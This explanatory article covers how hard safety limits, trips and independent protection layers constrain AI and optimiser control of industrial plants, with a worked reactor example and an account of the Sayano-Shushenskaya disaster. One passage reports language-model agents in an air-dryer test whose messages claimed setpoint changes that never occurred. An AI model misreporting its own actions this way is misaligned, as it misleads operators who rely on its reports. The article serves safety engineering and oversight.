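# Enforcing hard safety limits on AI-controlled industrial processes

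## How industrial plants are controlled and protected

Process control keeps the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in an industrial plant where they should be. Automatic controllers have done most of this work for decades. More recently, some chemical plants, cooling systems and power installations have given part of it to controllers that learn from data or calculate the most profitable way to run. These controllers save money by running equipment closer to its limits, so plants need safeguards, most of them older than AI, to prevent them from crossing limits that protect people or the vessel.

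An invented reactor, much simpler than a real one, serves as an example. A valve feeds raw material into a steel vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. The reactor normally runs at 185 °C. Its controller must keep it below 195 °C, a separate device stops the feed at 200 °C, and at 220 °C the vessel itself is in danger. Without cooling, the contents heat up by 3 °C a minute, or 4 °C at worst. Full cooling offsets 6 °C of heating a minute, so half cooling normally holds the temperature steady. The reactor makes more product when it is hotter, so a better controller can make more money by running it closer to 195 °C.

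### From a single loop to a learned controller

The simplest automation on this reactor is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and moves the cooling valve to reduce the difference. The cycle then repeats. With a setpoint of 185 °C and a reading of 187 °C, the controller might open the valve from 50% to 60%. If cooling rises in proportion to the opening, the water now removes 3.6 °C a minute while heating adds 3 °C, so the temperature falls by 0.6 °C a minute until the loop eases the valve back. Most such loops use the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) rule, which computes the valve position from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. These loops, the operators' screens and the routine logic form the control system, which safety standards call the basic process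 control system.

The layers above the loop, not the loop itself, calculate whether 185 °C is a good temperature to aim for. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes these layers in order. Real-time optimisation works out the best operating point for the whole plant, given prices and demand. A supervisory controller steers the plant towards that point, and the loops carry out its decisions within seconds.

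The supervisory controller is usually a model predictive controller. At each step it uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effects of different moves, and picks the plan that best meets its objectives within the stated constraints. It applies only the first move of that plan, then measures again and recalculates. On the reactor, cutting the cooling to a third would let the temperature rise by 1 °C a minute, so from 185 °C the model predicts 195 °C in ten minutes, and the chosen plan restores the cooling before then. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) describes how control suffers when the model represents the real process poorly, which is why engineers have to keep checking the model.

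Learned controllers are the newest type, and many are trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the total score over time. The finished rule, called a policy, takes the state of the plant and returns an action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a process much like the reactor, in which the state is a temperature and a concentration, the actions are settings such as coolant flow, and the penalty grows with energy use or distance from the target. Much of the training takes place in a simulator, because trial and error on a real reactor would include trying dangerous temperatures such as 220 °C. A policy can work at any level of control, tuning a PID loop, replacing it,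 or scheduling setpoints for a predictive controller underneath.

Predictive controllers and learned policies both choose actions to maximise a stated objective, and this similarity matters for safety. The term "optimiser" covers both.

### Advising, moving setpoints, moving valves

An AI can advise an operator, change setpoints, or move valves directly. An advisory AI might recommend a temperature of 190 °C, and the operator decides whether to enter it. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes advisory models at Evonik's sites in Marl and Antwerp, where operators review each recommendation before adjusting anything. In one distillation process, average daily steam use fell by 6% after operators got their dashboard in late 2024. This arrangement relies on the operator's judgement for protection, and that protection weakens if operators get used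 to accepting recommendations without checking them.

An AI that moves setpoints sends a target temperature, such as 190 °C, to the temperature loop on its own, and the loop still adjusts the valve. An AI that moves valves takes over the loop's job. Both can create the same physical danger, since a setpoint of 250 °C would also make the loop shut off the cooling, but setpoints are easier to check. A simple program can reject any requested temperature above 195 °C. Checking a valve command also requires knowing the reactor's state and where it is heading, because closing the cooling valve is sensible at 170 °C during start-up and dangerous at 194 °C.

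How closely people oversee an AI is separate from what the AI controls. An AI that changes only setpoints may still run all night with nobody watching. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes oversight with a scale from European aviation regulators, which runs from AI assisting a person, through the two working together, to AI operating autonomously.

Language-model agents are programs that combine the kind of model behind chatbots with software tools for reading measurements and issuing commands. In the design described in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the agent receives plant data as a stream of labelled events and sends commands to the equipment through ordinary software services. Such an agent mostly does what an operator does at a console. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant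 Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend using the agent only as a planner, with a separate program checking every proposal before it reaches the plant.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested this on a real air-drying plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. The agents could change one setpoint per run, and only through a fixed piece of checking code. They brought the humidity or temperature into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The checking code rejected 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a setpoint outside the run's permission. This count somewhat overstates how much the checker was needed, since nobody had told the agents which setpoint they could use and they had to find out from the rejections. More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents' messages described setpoint changes that never took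 place, which would have misled an operator who relied on them. In one of these runs, the messages reported five changes although the agents sent no commands in more than three hours.

AI agents can still prevent many plant stops. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column in 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened. With three of the four language models tested, agents whose actions were checked reduced the stops to between five and eight. Agents using the smallest model had 13 stops with no check, seven when fixed rules screened their actions, and 15 when a language model did the screening. In every configuration, the agents worked above the control system and could not bypass the automatic shutdowns.

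Government advice is more conservative than this research. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from seven countries. It advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

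### The layers of protection

Suppose the reactor is running at 185 °C and the cooling pump stops. The control system responds first by opening the cooling valve all the way, but no water is flowing, so the temperature climbs by 3 °C a minute.

The next protection is an alarm that prompts the operator to act. An alarm at 195 °C would sound after three minutes and twenty seconds and leave the operator 100 seconds to act before 200 °C, or 75 seconds at the worst-case heating rate. That is very little time to notice the alarm, work out the cause and respond. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Many systems are worse. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*, the Romanian refinery was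 producing more than two million alarms a month, about 46 a minute, before a clean-up cut the monthly figure to under 50,000. The industry guideline is at most one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady running.

At 200 °C, five minutes after the pump stopped, the safety instrumented system closes the reactor's feed, and the reaction dies down as the remaining material runs out. This system is a set of separate sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state. Closing the feed is a better choice than adding emergency cooling, because a shutdown that relied on cooling water would be useless in this accident. HSE warns that protective actions which need a continuing supply depend heavily on that supply.

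If the feed valve sticks, the temperature could reach 220 °C less than twelve minutes after the pump failed. The remaining layers are mechanical. A relief valve opens when the pressure inside overcomes a spring, and releases the contents to a place designed to receive them. Containment, such as a bund (a wall around the equipment that holds spilled liquid), limits how far a release spreads but does not prevent it.

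Layered protection works only if one fault cannot disable several layers at once. HSE therefore asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. It lists sensors, wiring, logic and valves among the things to separate, and also draws attention to shared power supplies and shared maintenance. The guidance also implies that an AI controller with no safety function still affects safety if its failures make the shutdown system act more often. Engineers call each occasion on which a shutdown is needed a demand, and an optimiser that runs the reactor at 194 °C instead of 185 °C can create more demands.

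### Trips and interlocks

A trip is an automatic shutdown triggered when a measurement crosses a set value. An interlock is logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. People in plants often use the two words loosely.

The reactor's trip closes the feed valve at 200 °C. An interlock on the same valve might block any command to open it unless cooling water is flowing. If an operator or an AI sends that command before the cooling pump has started, the valve stays shut and nothing hazardous happens. Once the pump is running, the same command goes through without a reset. If the pump later fails while the feed is open, this interlock has no command to block, and the temperature rises until the trip closes the feed.

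After a trip, the feed stays off until a person resets it, even if the reactor cools back to 180 °C. HSE's rule is that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification, whereas interlocks do so by nature. The rule matters more when an optimiser is in charge. If the feed came back by itself as soon as the temperature dropped below 200 °C, a controller whose objective favoured high temperature could run the reactor up to its trip point again and again. The plant would then be using its last automatic shutdown before the relief valve for routine temperature control.

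### What makes a limit hard

A hard limit must hold at every moment, not just on average, no matter how much extra product a violation would yield. A soft constraint can be violated, but each violation subtracts a penalty from the optimiser's score. If a minute at 198 °C violates a soft constraint, adding five points for extra product and subtracting three in penalties, then running at 198 °C is the correct choice under that scoring.

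A process can briefly exceed its temperature limit with little effect on its average. An eight-hour shift at 186 °C that included ten minutes at 221 °C would still average under 188 °C, climb and cool-down included. Limits stated as probabilities also allow such excursions, though the problem is milder. Bloor and colleagues write the general control problem with a condition that the plant stays within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, where δ = 0 means full enforcement. With one-minute steps, a δ of 0.001 permits almost nine hours a year outside the limit. They also note that the standard framework for reinforcement learning with constraints typically satisfies those constraints only in expectation, which is usually not good enough in engineering.

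Writing the limit into the optimiser as an absolute prohibition helps, but it does not replace a trip, because the optimiser's own errors can defeat it. Suppose the optimiser's temperature sensor reads 8 °C low. The optimiser calculates that the reactor is at 194 °C, within its 195 °C limit, when the real temperature is 202 °C. Stricter wording would not help, because the rule is checked against the same wrong temperature. A wrong model, a software fault or a bad round of retraining can make the internal limit fail in the same way. A trip with its own sensor, logic and valve would have closed the feed at 200 °C regardless of the optimiser's calculation. Trips fail too, and engineers estimate how often, but if a trip shares nothing with the optimiser, it would have to fail separately on the same occasion for the temperature to keep rising.

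### Where learned controllers run today

Oil refining seems to have the most closed-loop AI applications, in which the AI's output goes to the plant without a person entering it. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024), the US supplier Imubit counted more than 90 of them in large processing plants. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) explains how engineers build one such refinery optimiser. They first use years of operating and laboratory data to estimate quantities that the plant measures only occasionally, and then train a neural network on historical data to simulate the process.

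Direct control by reinforcement learning is rarer. A distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Japan has run this way for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa run the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that they reduced the use of steam and of amine, the absorbing chemical, by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. Yokogawa connected the controllers to the existing control system to keep the plant's own safety functions. The installation was still under detailed evaluation in October 2025, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

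Cooling is the other established field, and Google is its best-known user, though Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that other companies were only starting trials in July 2026. Language-model agents seem less established. Joo and Kim worked on a test plant, and Vyas and Mercangöz on a simulated one. Evonik's models in Marl and Antwerp only advise for now, but the company is already developing automatic transfer of their results to the plant control systems.

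## How an optimiser pushes a process past a safe limit

An optimiser can take a process past a safe limit even when its software has no faults. It picks the actions that score best given its objective, limits, model and measurements, so an error or gap in any of these can make it choose a dangerous one. The invented, simplified reactor example shows how this happens and what an engineer would notice in the plant's records.

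### Profit lies at the limit

The most profitable temperature the reactor's rules allow is just under 195 °C, so an optimiser working as designed moves the temperature towards that limit. It can stay closer to the limit if it holds the temperature more steadily.

Suppose operators run the reactor at an average of 185 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 5 °C of the average. An optimiser then cuts the standard deviation to 1 °C. It can now raise the average to 193 °C and still keep the 195 °C limit two standard deviations away, as the operators did. If the readings follow a bell curve, the reactor spends 2.3% of its time above the limit in both cases, or about 200 hours a year. Neither record would satisfy a hard limit, but a manager who compared only the time above the limit would find no difference. If the cooling fails and the reactor heats at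 the worst-case rate of 4 °C a minute, it goes from its average temperature to the limit in 30 seconds under the optimiser, compared with 2.5 minutes under the operators.

| | Operators | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 185 °C | 193 °C |
| Standard deviation | 5 °C | 1 °C |
| Time spent above 195 °C | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| From lost cooling to the trip at 200 °C | 3.75 minutes | 1.75 minutes |
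| From lost cooling to danger at 220 °C, if the trip fails | 8.75 minutes | 6.75 minutes |

Those two minutes matter most to the protections that act before the trip. For example, a standby pump might need two minutes to restore the water flow. If the reactor starts at 185 °C, it peaks at 193 °C and cools down again. If it starts at 193 °C, it reaches 200 °C fifteen seconds before the water returns, and the trip stops the plant. The trip still has five minutes to work, because the reactor takes as long as before to climb from 200 °C to 220 °C, but the plant now trips in some cases where it used to recover.

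Averages make the operators look slightly safer than they are, because their reactor is sometimes hot too. About one in 18 pump failures would happen at 193 °C or above under the operators, compared with one in two under the optimiser.

Steadier control also has a safety benefit. On the operators' bell curve, the temperature reaches 200 °C about 0.13% of the time, so ordinary fluctuation alone would sometimes trip the plant. Under the optimiser, it almost never would. Whether the trip has to act more or less often in total depends on how often the cooling fails. The optimiser could also hold 185 °C with its 1 °C spread, which would be safer than the operators' control both in normal running and when the cooling fails. The added risk comes from using the steadier control to run hotter and produce more, which shortens the warning by 15 seconds for each degree.

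The plant's recorded temperatures vary less and move closer to 195 °C, while the monthly count of violations stays flat. A more revealing measure is how long the reactor would take to trip if cooling stopped now. Software can calculate this every minute from the current temperature and the worst-case heating rate. The result would overestimate the time left in a real reactor, because a hotter reaction usually gives off heat faster, which the example ignores.

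### A constraint nobody wrote down

An optimiser has only the limits that someone gave it, whereas operators also avoid many things that no written rule covers. For example, they know that a certain valve sticks if they work it too hard, or that a pump sounds wrong at low flow.

Suppose the engineers give the reactor's optimiser the 195 °C limit and control of the feed valve. Small, frequent changes to the feed hold the temperature steadier than large, occasional ones, so the optimiser moves the valve every ten seconds. That is 8,640 movements a day, more than the 7,300 that operators adjusting the valve 20 times a day would make in a year. The temperature record looks excellent while the valve wears out. If the trip relies on the same valve to stop the feed, this wear also weakens the plant's protection.

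Limits set one variable at a time leave another kind of gap. The reactor might have a temperature limit of 195 °C and a separate limit on feed rate, and operators might never have come near both at once. The optimiser will, because the reactor makes the most product when temperature and feed rate are both high. The reaction might then heat the vessel faster than 4 °C a minute, which would invalidate every calculation that treats that rate as the worst case. Above 6 °C a minute, even full cooling could not hold the temperature.

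Missing constraints are hard to find in the data because every reading on the screen is within its limit. The evidence is in quantities that the objective leaves out, such as the total distance a valve has travelled, the number of maintenance orders, or alarms on neighbouring equipment. Operators' interventions are especially informative, because operators who keep switching the optimiser off in the same circumstances are probably enforcing an unwritten rule. Engineers can also check the plant's history for the combinations of temperature, feed and cooling that the optimiser uses, and look closely at any that operators never used.

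### A penalty cheaper than compliance

Whether a soft constraint holds depends on market prices as well as on the penalty. Suppose each degree above a 195 °C limit adds two points a minute to the optimiser's score in product value and subtracts three as a penalty. The optimiser stays below the limit because each degree above it loses a point. If the product's market price then doubles, each degree adds four points and still subtracts three, so the best-scoring choice is to run as hot as the other limits allow, even though nobody has changed the controller.

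Many designers use a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which barely punishes small violations. This avoids the sudden flip, but it also guarantees some violation. If each degree earns *g* points and a violation of *x* degrees loses *wx*² points, the total is *gx* − *wx*², which is highest when *x* = *g*/(2*w*). With *g* at 2 and *w* at 0.5, the optimiser runs two degrees over the limit, at 197 °C. Making the penalty ten times heavier cuts the excess to 0.2 °C, but no finite penalty cuts it to zero. If the product price doubles under the original penalty, the excess doubles to 4 °C and the process runs at 199 °C. An engineer can spot this by plotting the excess against the day's product price, because the two rise together.

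The price a plant puts on shutdowns can mislead an optimiser in the same way. In the simulated acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, the 18 fault scenarios that ended in a stop cost $399,000 under their assumed prices, or about $22,000 each. Suppose an optimiser earned an extra $100 an hour by running hotter and caused one additional stop every two weeks. It would gain $33,600 in that time and lose $22,000, so the calculation would favour running hotter. But the calculation omits what happens if the trip fails, and the additional stops would place 26 more demands on the trip each year.

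Rare disasters are a further problem for controllers that learn by trial and error, because even a huge penalty has no effect on learning until the controller incurs it. If a runaway reaction occurs on average once in 10,000 simulated hours, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 hours of training will not include one.

### Errors where the optimiser searches

Every model of a plant is somewhat wrong. Even if the errors average to zero across all settings, they can be dangerous when an optimiser chooses the settings, because it favours those where the model is too optimistic.

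Suppose a hundred combinations of feed rate and cooling would all give the same output, and each would take the reactor to a peak of 196 °C, one degree over a limit of 195 °C. The model's predictions are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. An optimiser that picks the combination with the lowest predicted peak will, on average, pick one with a prediction of about 191 °C, which appears to be four degrees inside the limit. The average error is therefore about 5 °C. With ten combinations it would be about 3 °C, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. In practice, neighbouring settings tend to share the same error, which reduces the effect. However, models are usually least accurate in conditions the plant has seldom visited, and an optimiser searching for extra profit often ends up in those conditions.

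Policies trained in a simulator can come to depend on its errors. Suppose the simulated cooling takes effect at once, while the real jacket needs 30 seconds. The policy learns that it can leave the cooling off until the temperature reaches 194.5 °C and then open the valve fully. The temperature peaks there in the simulator, but in the real reactor it climbs for another half-minute at 3 °C a minute and reaches 196 °C. The policy would do this on every run, and every test in the simulator would wrongly show that it was safe.

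Frequent measurement corrects much of this. A predictive controller that recalculates every few seconds will detect that the temperature is above its forecast and respond. But it cannot measure what has not happened yet, such as how well full cooling would work in an emergency, so it still has to rely on the model for that.

Over the historical data, the difference between measured and predicted reactor temperature should scatter evenly around zero. If the reactor runs consistently hotter than predicted after the optimiser takes over, the optimiser has probably moved it into conditions where the model is wrong. Checking the model against the historical data will not reveal this error, because those data come mostly from other conditions.

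### A plant that no longer matches its training data

A model that is accurate when engineers install it can also become wrong later. Mineral deposits build up inside the cooling jacket, a new batch of catalyst makes the reaction faster, or a supplier changes the raw material. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the main unsolved problems for language-model agents in industry and describes these agents as still unable to keep adapting when the data drift or the task changes.

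Suppose deposits in the jacket gradually reduce full cooling from 6 °C a minute to 4 °C. The temperature chart shows nothing alarming, because the valve opens to 75% instead of 50% to offset the normal heating of 3 °C a minute. But if heating then rises to the worst case of 4 °C a minute, a fully open valve can only hold the temperature steady, and a reactor that is already too hot cannot cool down while the feed continues. An optimiser that relies on its original model will keep running at 193 °C, because its emergency plan still assumes full cooling of 6 °C a minute.

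If the cooling valve has to open further each month to hold the same temperature, either the reaction is giving off more heat or the jacket is removing heat less effectively, and both are reasons to run cooler. An experienced operator might notice this and lower the temperature, but a learned policy would do so only if its training included operation with a fouled jacket.

Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but it can narrow the range of data the model learns from. After a year at 193 °C with a 1 °C spread, about 95% of the recent readings lie between 191 °C and 195 °C. A model trained only on those readings would describe this band very well but have almost no information about start-ups, restarts after a trip, or other unusual conditions, when people most need it to be right.

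### A sensor that drifts

Sensors wear, foul and go out of calibration, often slowly. If the reactor's temperature sensor starts reading low, the optimiser reduces the cooling until the reading returns to 193 °C, and the real temperature rises by the amount of the error.

Suppose the reading falls behind by another 0.5 °C each week. That is less than 0.1 °C a day, too little to stand out against a normal spread of 1 °C. After four weeks the reactor is really at 195 °C, and after fourteen weeks it is at 200 °C, where the trip, which has a separate sensor, should stop the feed. The chart still shows a steady 193 °C, and output improves because the reactor is hotter. A manager could easily think the optimiser is getting better. A score that combines output with the measured temperature will also improve, so a controller that keeps learning from that score will be rewarded for running the reactor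 hotter than the chart shows.

A drifting sensor can be detected only by comparing it with other measurements. The gap between the control sensor and the trip's sensor widens, the cooling water leaves the jacket warmer than the displayed reactor temperature would explain, and product appears faster than it should at 193 °C. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that faults in process plants often produce only subtle symptoms that change with the state of the plant, which makes early detection difficult.

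Researchers at RISE, Sweden's state research institute, tested whether AI agents could detect this kind of fault. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics trade publication, reports that they had agents monitor a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The agents had to diagnose faults and could request actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor then gradually began to give wrong values. None of the models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm.

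This is a discouraging result, since finding faults was part of the agents' job. It is difficult to know how far it generalises, because Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or say how many there were. It also mentions no comparison with human operators or a simple statistical check, either of which might also have missed the drift. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, attributed the result mainly to the agents' tools. He said that "An agent is exactly as good as its tools let it see", and exactly as dangerous as its tools let it act. Readings are of little use without context. For example, a temperature of 50 °C is normal in a timber dryer but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system.

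The more successful agents in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant give his explanation some support. They received the output of statistical monitoring and fault-diagnosis tools, along with a structured store of knowledge about the plant. The faults and models differed, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

RISE is working on ways to label industrial data with what each sensor measures, its location, its unit and its plausible values. The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova funds the work as part of OTTO, a project that runs from April 2026 to April 2029 with 11.8 million kronor (*Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, 2026). Labels would help an agent notice an implausible reading, but a drifting sensor can give plausible readings for months. Calibration addresses drift more directly. In RISE's *Trustworthy AI with Quality-Assured Measurements and Validated Models*,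 measurement researcher Olle Penttinen argues that trustworthy models need traceable measurements, which are readings that a chain of calibrations ties to a known standard.

### Controllers that use up each other's margins

A plant may have several optimisers, each controlling its own equipment. Each can stay within its own limits while together they remove a safety margin that none of them was set up to protect.

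Suppose a second optimiser runs the reactor's cooling pump to save electricity. The cooling valve is half open, which suggests wasted pumping, so the optimiser slows the pump until the valve has to open to 90% to hold the temperature. This is sensible practice in many cooling systems. But at the lower pump speed, full cooling removes only about 3.3 °C a minute instead of 6 °C. If heating then rises to 4 °C a minute, the temperature climbs by almost 0.7 °C a minute even with the valve fully open. From 193 °C, it reaches the trip temperature in ten and a half minutes. If the pump's optimiser recalculates only every fifteen minutes, the plant may shut down before the pump speeds up.

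Neither controller's records would look unusual on their own, so an engineer has to compare them to notice that the valve has moved close to fully open while the pump has slowed. Two controllers can also keep correcting for each other's last correction, in which case their commands rise and fall with the same period.

Communication between language-model agents does not yet solve this. *Industrial Agentic AI* notes that common protocols now let agents from different suppliers exchange messages, but that the agents still lack enough awareness of the whole process to coordinate well as conditions change.

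### The Sayano-Shushenskaya disaster

On 17 August 2009, a turbine tore loose from its mountings at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant in southern Siberia, and 75 people died. Ordinary automatic controls, not AI, were adjusting the turbines to meet the needs of the power grid, and they kept doing so while vibration broke that turbine apart.

Sayano-Shushenskaya had ten turbines of 640 MW each. Four aluminium smelters, whose demand fluctuated sharply, made up about 70% of the load on the regional grid. According to Water Power Magazine, the Bratsk plant normally followed these swings while Sayano-Shushenskaya ran at a steadier load. From 2002 the grid's owner pushed for better control of its frequency, which drifts when supply and demand do not match. It ordered its Siberian plants to install joint load control, a system that automatically divides the required power among a plant's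 turbines. Operators had previously set each turbine's load by hand. The system entered service at Sayano-Shushenskaya in the first half of 2009.

At roughly 40% to 60% of full power, the water leaving the wheel of a turbine of this type forms a vortex that shakes the whole machine. Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022) summarises a lecture by the hydropower engineer Don Erpenbeck, who says that passing through this "rough zone" feels like an earthquake and that operators try to cross it quickly and seldom. The official investigation put Unit 2's rough zone at 265 to 570 MW, which left a usable band of only 70 MW above it, up to the rated 640 MW.

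Unit 2 was already in poor condition and two months short of its 30-year design life. A refurbishment between January and March 2009 improved its speed control but did not cure its vibration. POWER, a trade magazine for the electricity industry, found from the plant's logs that the vibration grew fourfold between late April and August. In early August the plant took Unit 2 out of service because of the vibration and held it in reserve.

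On the evening of 16 August, a fire at Bratsk cut its communications with the grid's control centre. The dispatchers told Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over following demand, and an automatic system at the control centre took direct control of most of its turbines. At 11:14 pm the dispatchers decided to start Unit 2 as well, which they considered the plant's most reliable turbine because it had recently been refurbished. It became the lead unit and so took the largest swings in load. Erpenbeck argues that Unit 2 should have been the last choice.

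Over the next nine hours, the plant's total output varied between 2,800 and 4,415 MW. Unit 2's load changed twelve times between midnight and 2:30 am. Water Power Magazine, drawing on the official report, says the unit went through the rough zone about six times in the hours before the failure, while Engineering New Zealand reports four times within a single hour. The two figures are probably compatible. Erpenbeck describes the turbine running at 600 MW at midnight, dropping to low power for the night, and then going up, down, up and down again in the morning. The start-up and the drop after midnight would account for two crossings and the morning for the other four, with the last one unfinished when the turbine failed.

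By morning, Unit 2's vibration had reached 840 micrometres. POWER gives the maximum acceptable value as 160 micrometres and Engineering New Zealand as a little under 200, so the vibration was more than four times either limit. No other turbine exceeded 200 micrometres. A vibration trip should have stopped the machine long before this, but the plant had no effective one. Three accounts differ on why, but in all of them the decision to stop the turbine depended on people. POWER says that the new vibration monitoring system was working, but that operators could not rely on it because nobody had officially accepted it for continuous use. Engineering New Zealand says that operators switched off alarms that kept sounding. Another account, cited by Water Power Magazine, says that the monitoring was out of service altogether.

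At 8:00 am, Unit 2 was producing 605 MW. By 8:13 the joint load control system had reduced it to 475 MW, in the middle of the rough zone, to match what the grid needed, and the operators did not object. The plant's operating rules identified the rough zone, but the automatic system did not keep the turbine out of it. Seconds later the bolts holding down the turbine's cover gave way. Water under pressure from a 212-metre drop threw the cover, the wheel and the generator's rotor up into the turbine hall. The hall normally held about 12 operators, but more than 100 workers were there that morning for repairs. According to Engineering New Zealand, many of the dead were on a team investigating the vibration.

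The flood then caused short circuits that cut the plant's power, including the supply for closing the gates that let water into the turbines. Units 7 and 9 kept running because their shutdown systems failed to trip, and only one unit's gates closed automatically. Staff had to climb the dam in the dark and close the intake gates by hand, breaking down metal doors because nobody had the keys. It took them more than an hour to stop the water.

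Investigators agree that metal fatigue had weakened the bolts. Of the 80 that held the cover, 41 had fatigue cracks, and six others apparently had no nuts. The dispute is over what finally made them fail. The Russian safety regulator's report of October 2009 blamed the fatigue itself, caused by long-running vibration and poor maintenance. An article in Water Power Magazine argues that fatigue does not explain the violence of the event. When the turbine was running, the flow pushed it down with around 7,500 tonnes of force and weight added about 1,500 tonnes, against perhaps 2,000 tonnes pushing the cover up. On these figures, the cover should have stayed in place even without its bolts. Fatigue in Unit 2 also does not explain why Units 7 and 9 failed in a similar way.

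The author suggests instead that Unit 2 suddenly lost its load and its gates closed too fast. The water below the wheel would have pulled away, left a cavity, and then slammed back upwards. The author calls this speculative because detailed drawings of the turbine were not available. Erpenbeck lists a pressure surge of this kind, a short circuit, and an imbalance that pulled the generator's rotor into its fixed outer part as possible triggers.

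The answer affects how much blame falls on the control system. According to the regulator, automatic load control added a night of harsh running to months of accumulated damage. A Water Power Magazine article raises the possibility that engineers had also set the turbine's gates to move dangerously fast so that the plant could respond more quickly to the grid. If so, controlling the grid's frequency would have both worn out the bolts and supplied the force that broke them.

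## Setting the limits

An optimiser runs a process as close to its limits as it can, so the plant's safety depends on those limits being right. Engineers set them by working backwards from the condition that damages the equipment, leaving room at each step for errors and delays. For the example reactor, they start at 220 °C and finish with the target temperature.

### Working backwards from damage

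A fuel tank is the simplest real case, because with a steady inflow the level rises by the same amount each minute. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written after a tank at Britain's Buncefield depot overflowed and the fuel exploded, gives the example of a 20-metre-tall tank with a roof that floats on the fuel. The roof hits a structural bar when the fuel reaches 19.5 m, and the level can rise by 4 cm a minute. The trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, so it is set 8 cm lower, at 19.42 m. The alarm is set at 19.22 m to allow five minutes before the trip. Allowing another five minutes for the ordinary stop gives a normal fill level of 19.02 m.

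These allowances take up 48 cm of the tank. Another tank in the same guidance also fills at 4 cm a minute but has no automatic trip. Its owner timed staff in emergency exercises and allows ten minutes for every step, so the normal fill level is 1.2 m below the overfill level. The slower protection therefore takes up 72 cm more of the tank.

The starting point is often harder to find than it is for a tank. Engineers may be very unsure when a vessel would actually fail, so they use its design limit instead (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016, *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*). When several pieces of equipment are connected, the weakest may set the limit for all of them. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, describes new steam pipes at a UK refinery that could withstand 480 °C but joined older pipes designed for 280 °C, so the steam system had to protect the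 older pipes.

### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time from a failure to the harmful event if no protection acts. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the distance to the danger point by the rate of change. At the reactor's worst-case heating rate, this gives 8.75 minutes from 185 °C and 6.75 minutes from 193 °C.

The trip cannot use all of the process safety time, because it acts only once the temperature reaches the trip setting. Gould therefore divides that time into the part before the trip activates and the part left for it to work. On the reactor, the second part is 5 minutes.

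Engineers use the term "process safety time" for different intervals. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures it from the trip point, while Akintoye and Harrow measure it from the alarm. With an alarm at 195 °C, the reactor's process safety time could be 8.75, 6.25 or 5 minutes, depending on the definition. An engineer who thought the trip had 8.75 minutes to work might accept one that was much too slow.

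The simple division is also only as accurate as the rate it uses. Soponpalarom (2026), in *Process Safety Time (PST)*, compared it with computer simulation for two gas vessels at Chevron Thailand. The division gave 5.5 and 4.6 seconds, and the simulation gave 15.3 and 6.0 seconds, so the division was more cautious. For a reactor, the division can instead overestimate the time, because many reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the heating rate started at 4 °C a minute and grew by 5% with each degree, the climb from 193 °C to 220 °C would take less than four minutes instead of 6.75. The example avoids this problem by treating 4 °C a minute as the fastest heating rate at any temperature.

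Soponpalarom also found multiple cases where the protection needed more time than the process allowed. The causes included delays that engineers had not accounted for and design assumptions that no longer matched how the plant ran.

### From 220 °C to a trip at 200 °C

Suppose the cooling fails and the reactor heats up towards its 200 °C trip setting. The trip's sensor may read 2 °C low, so the real temperature could be 202 °C when the trip acts. The sensor, logic and valve take a minute to stop the feed, which adds 4 °C. The material already in the vessel keeps reacting and adds another 8 °C. The temperature peaks at 214 °C, 6 °C below the 220 °C limit. The three allowances total 14 °C, so the trip could be set no higher than 206 °C.

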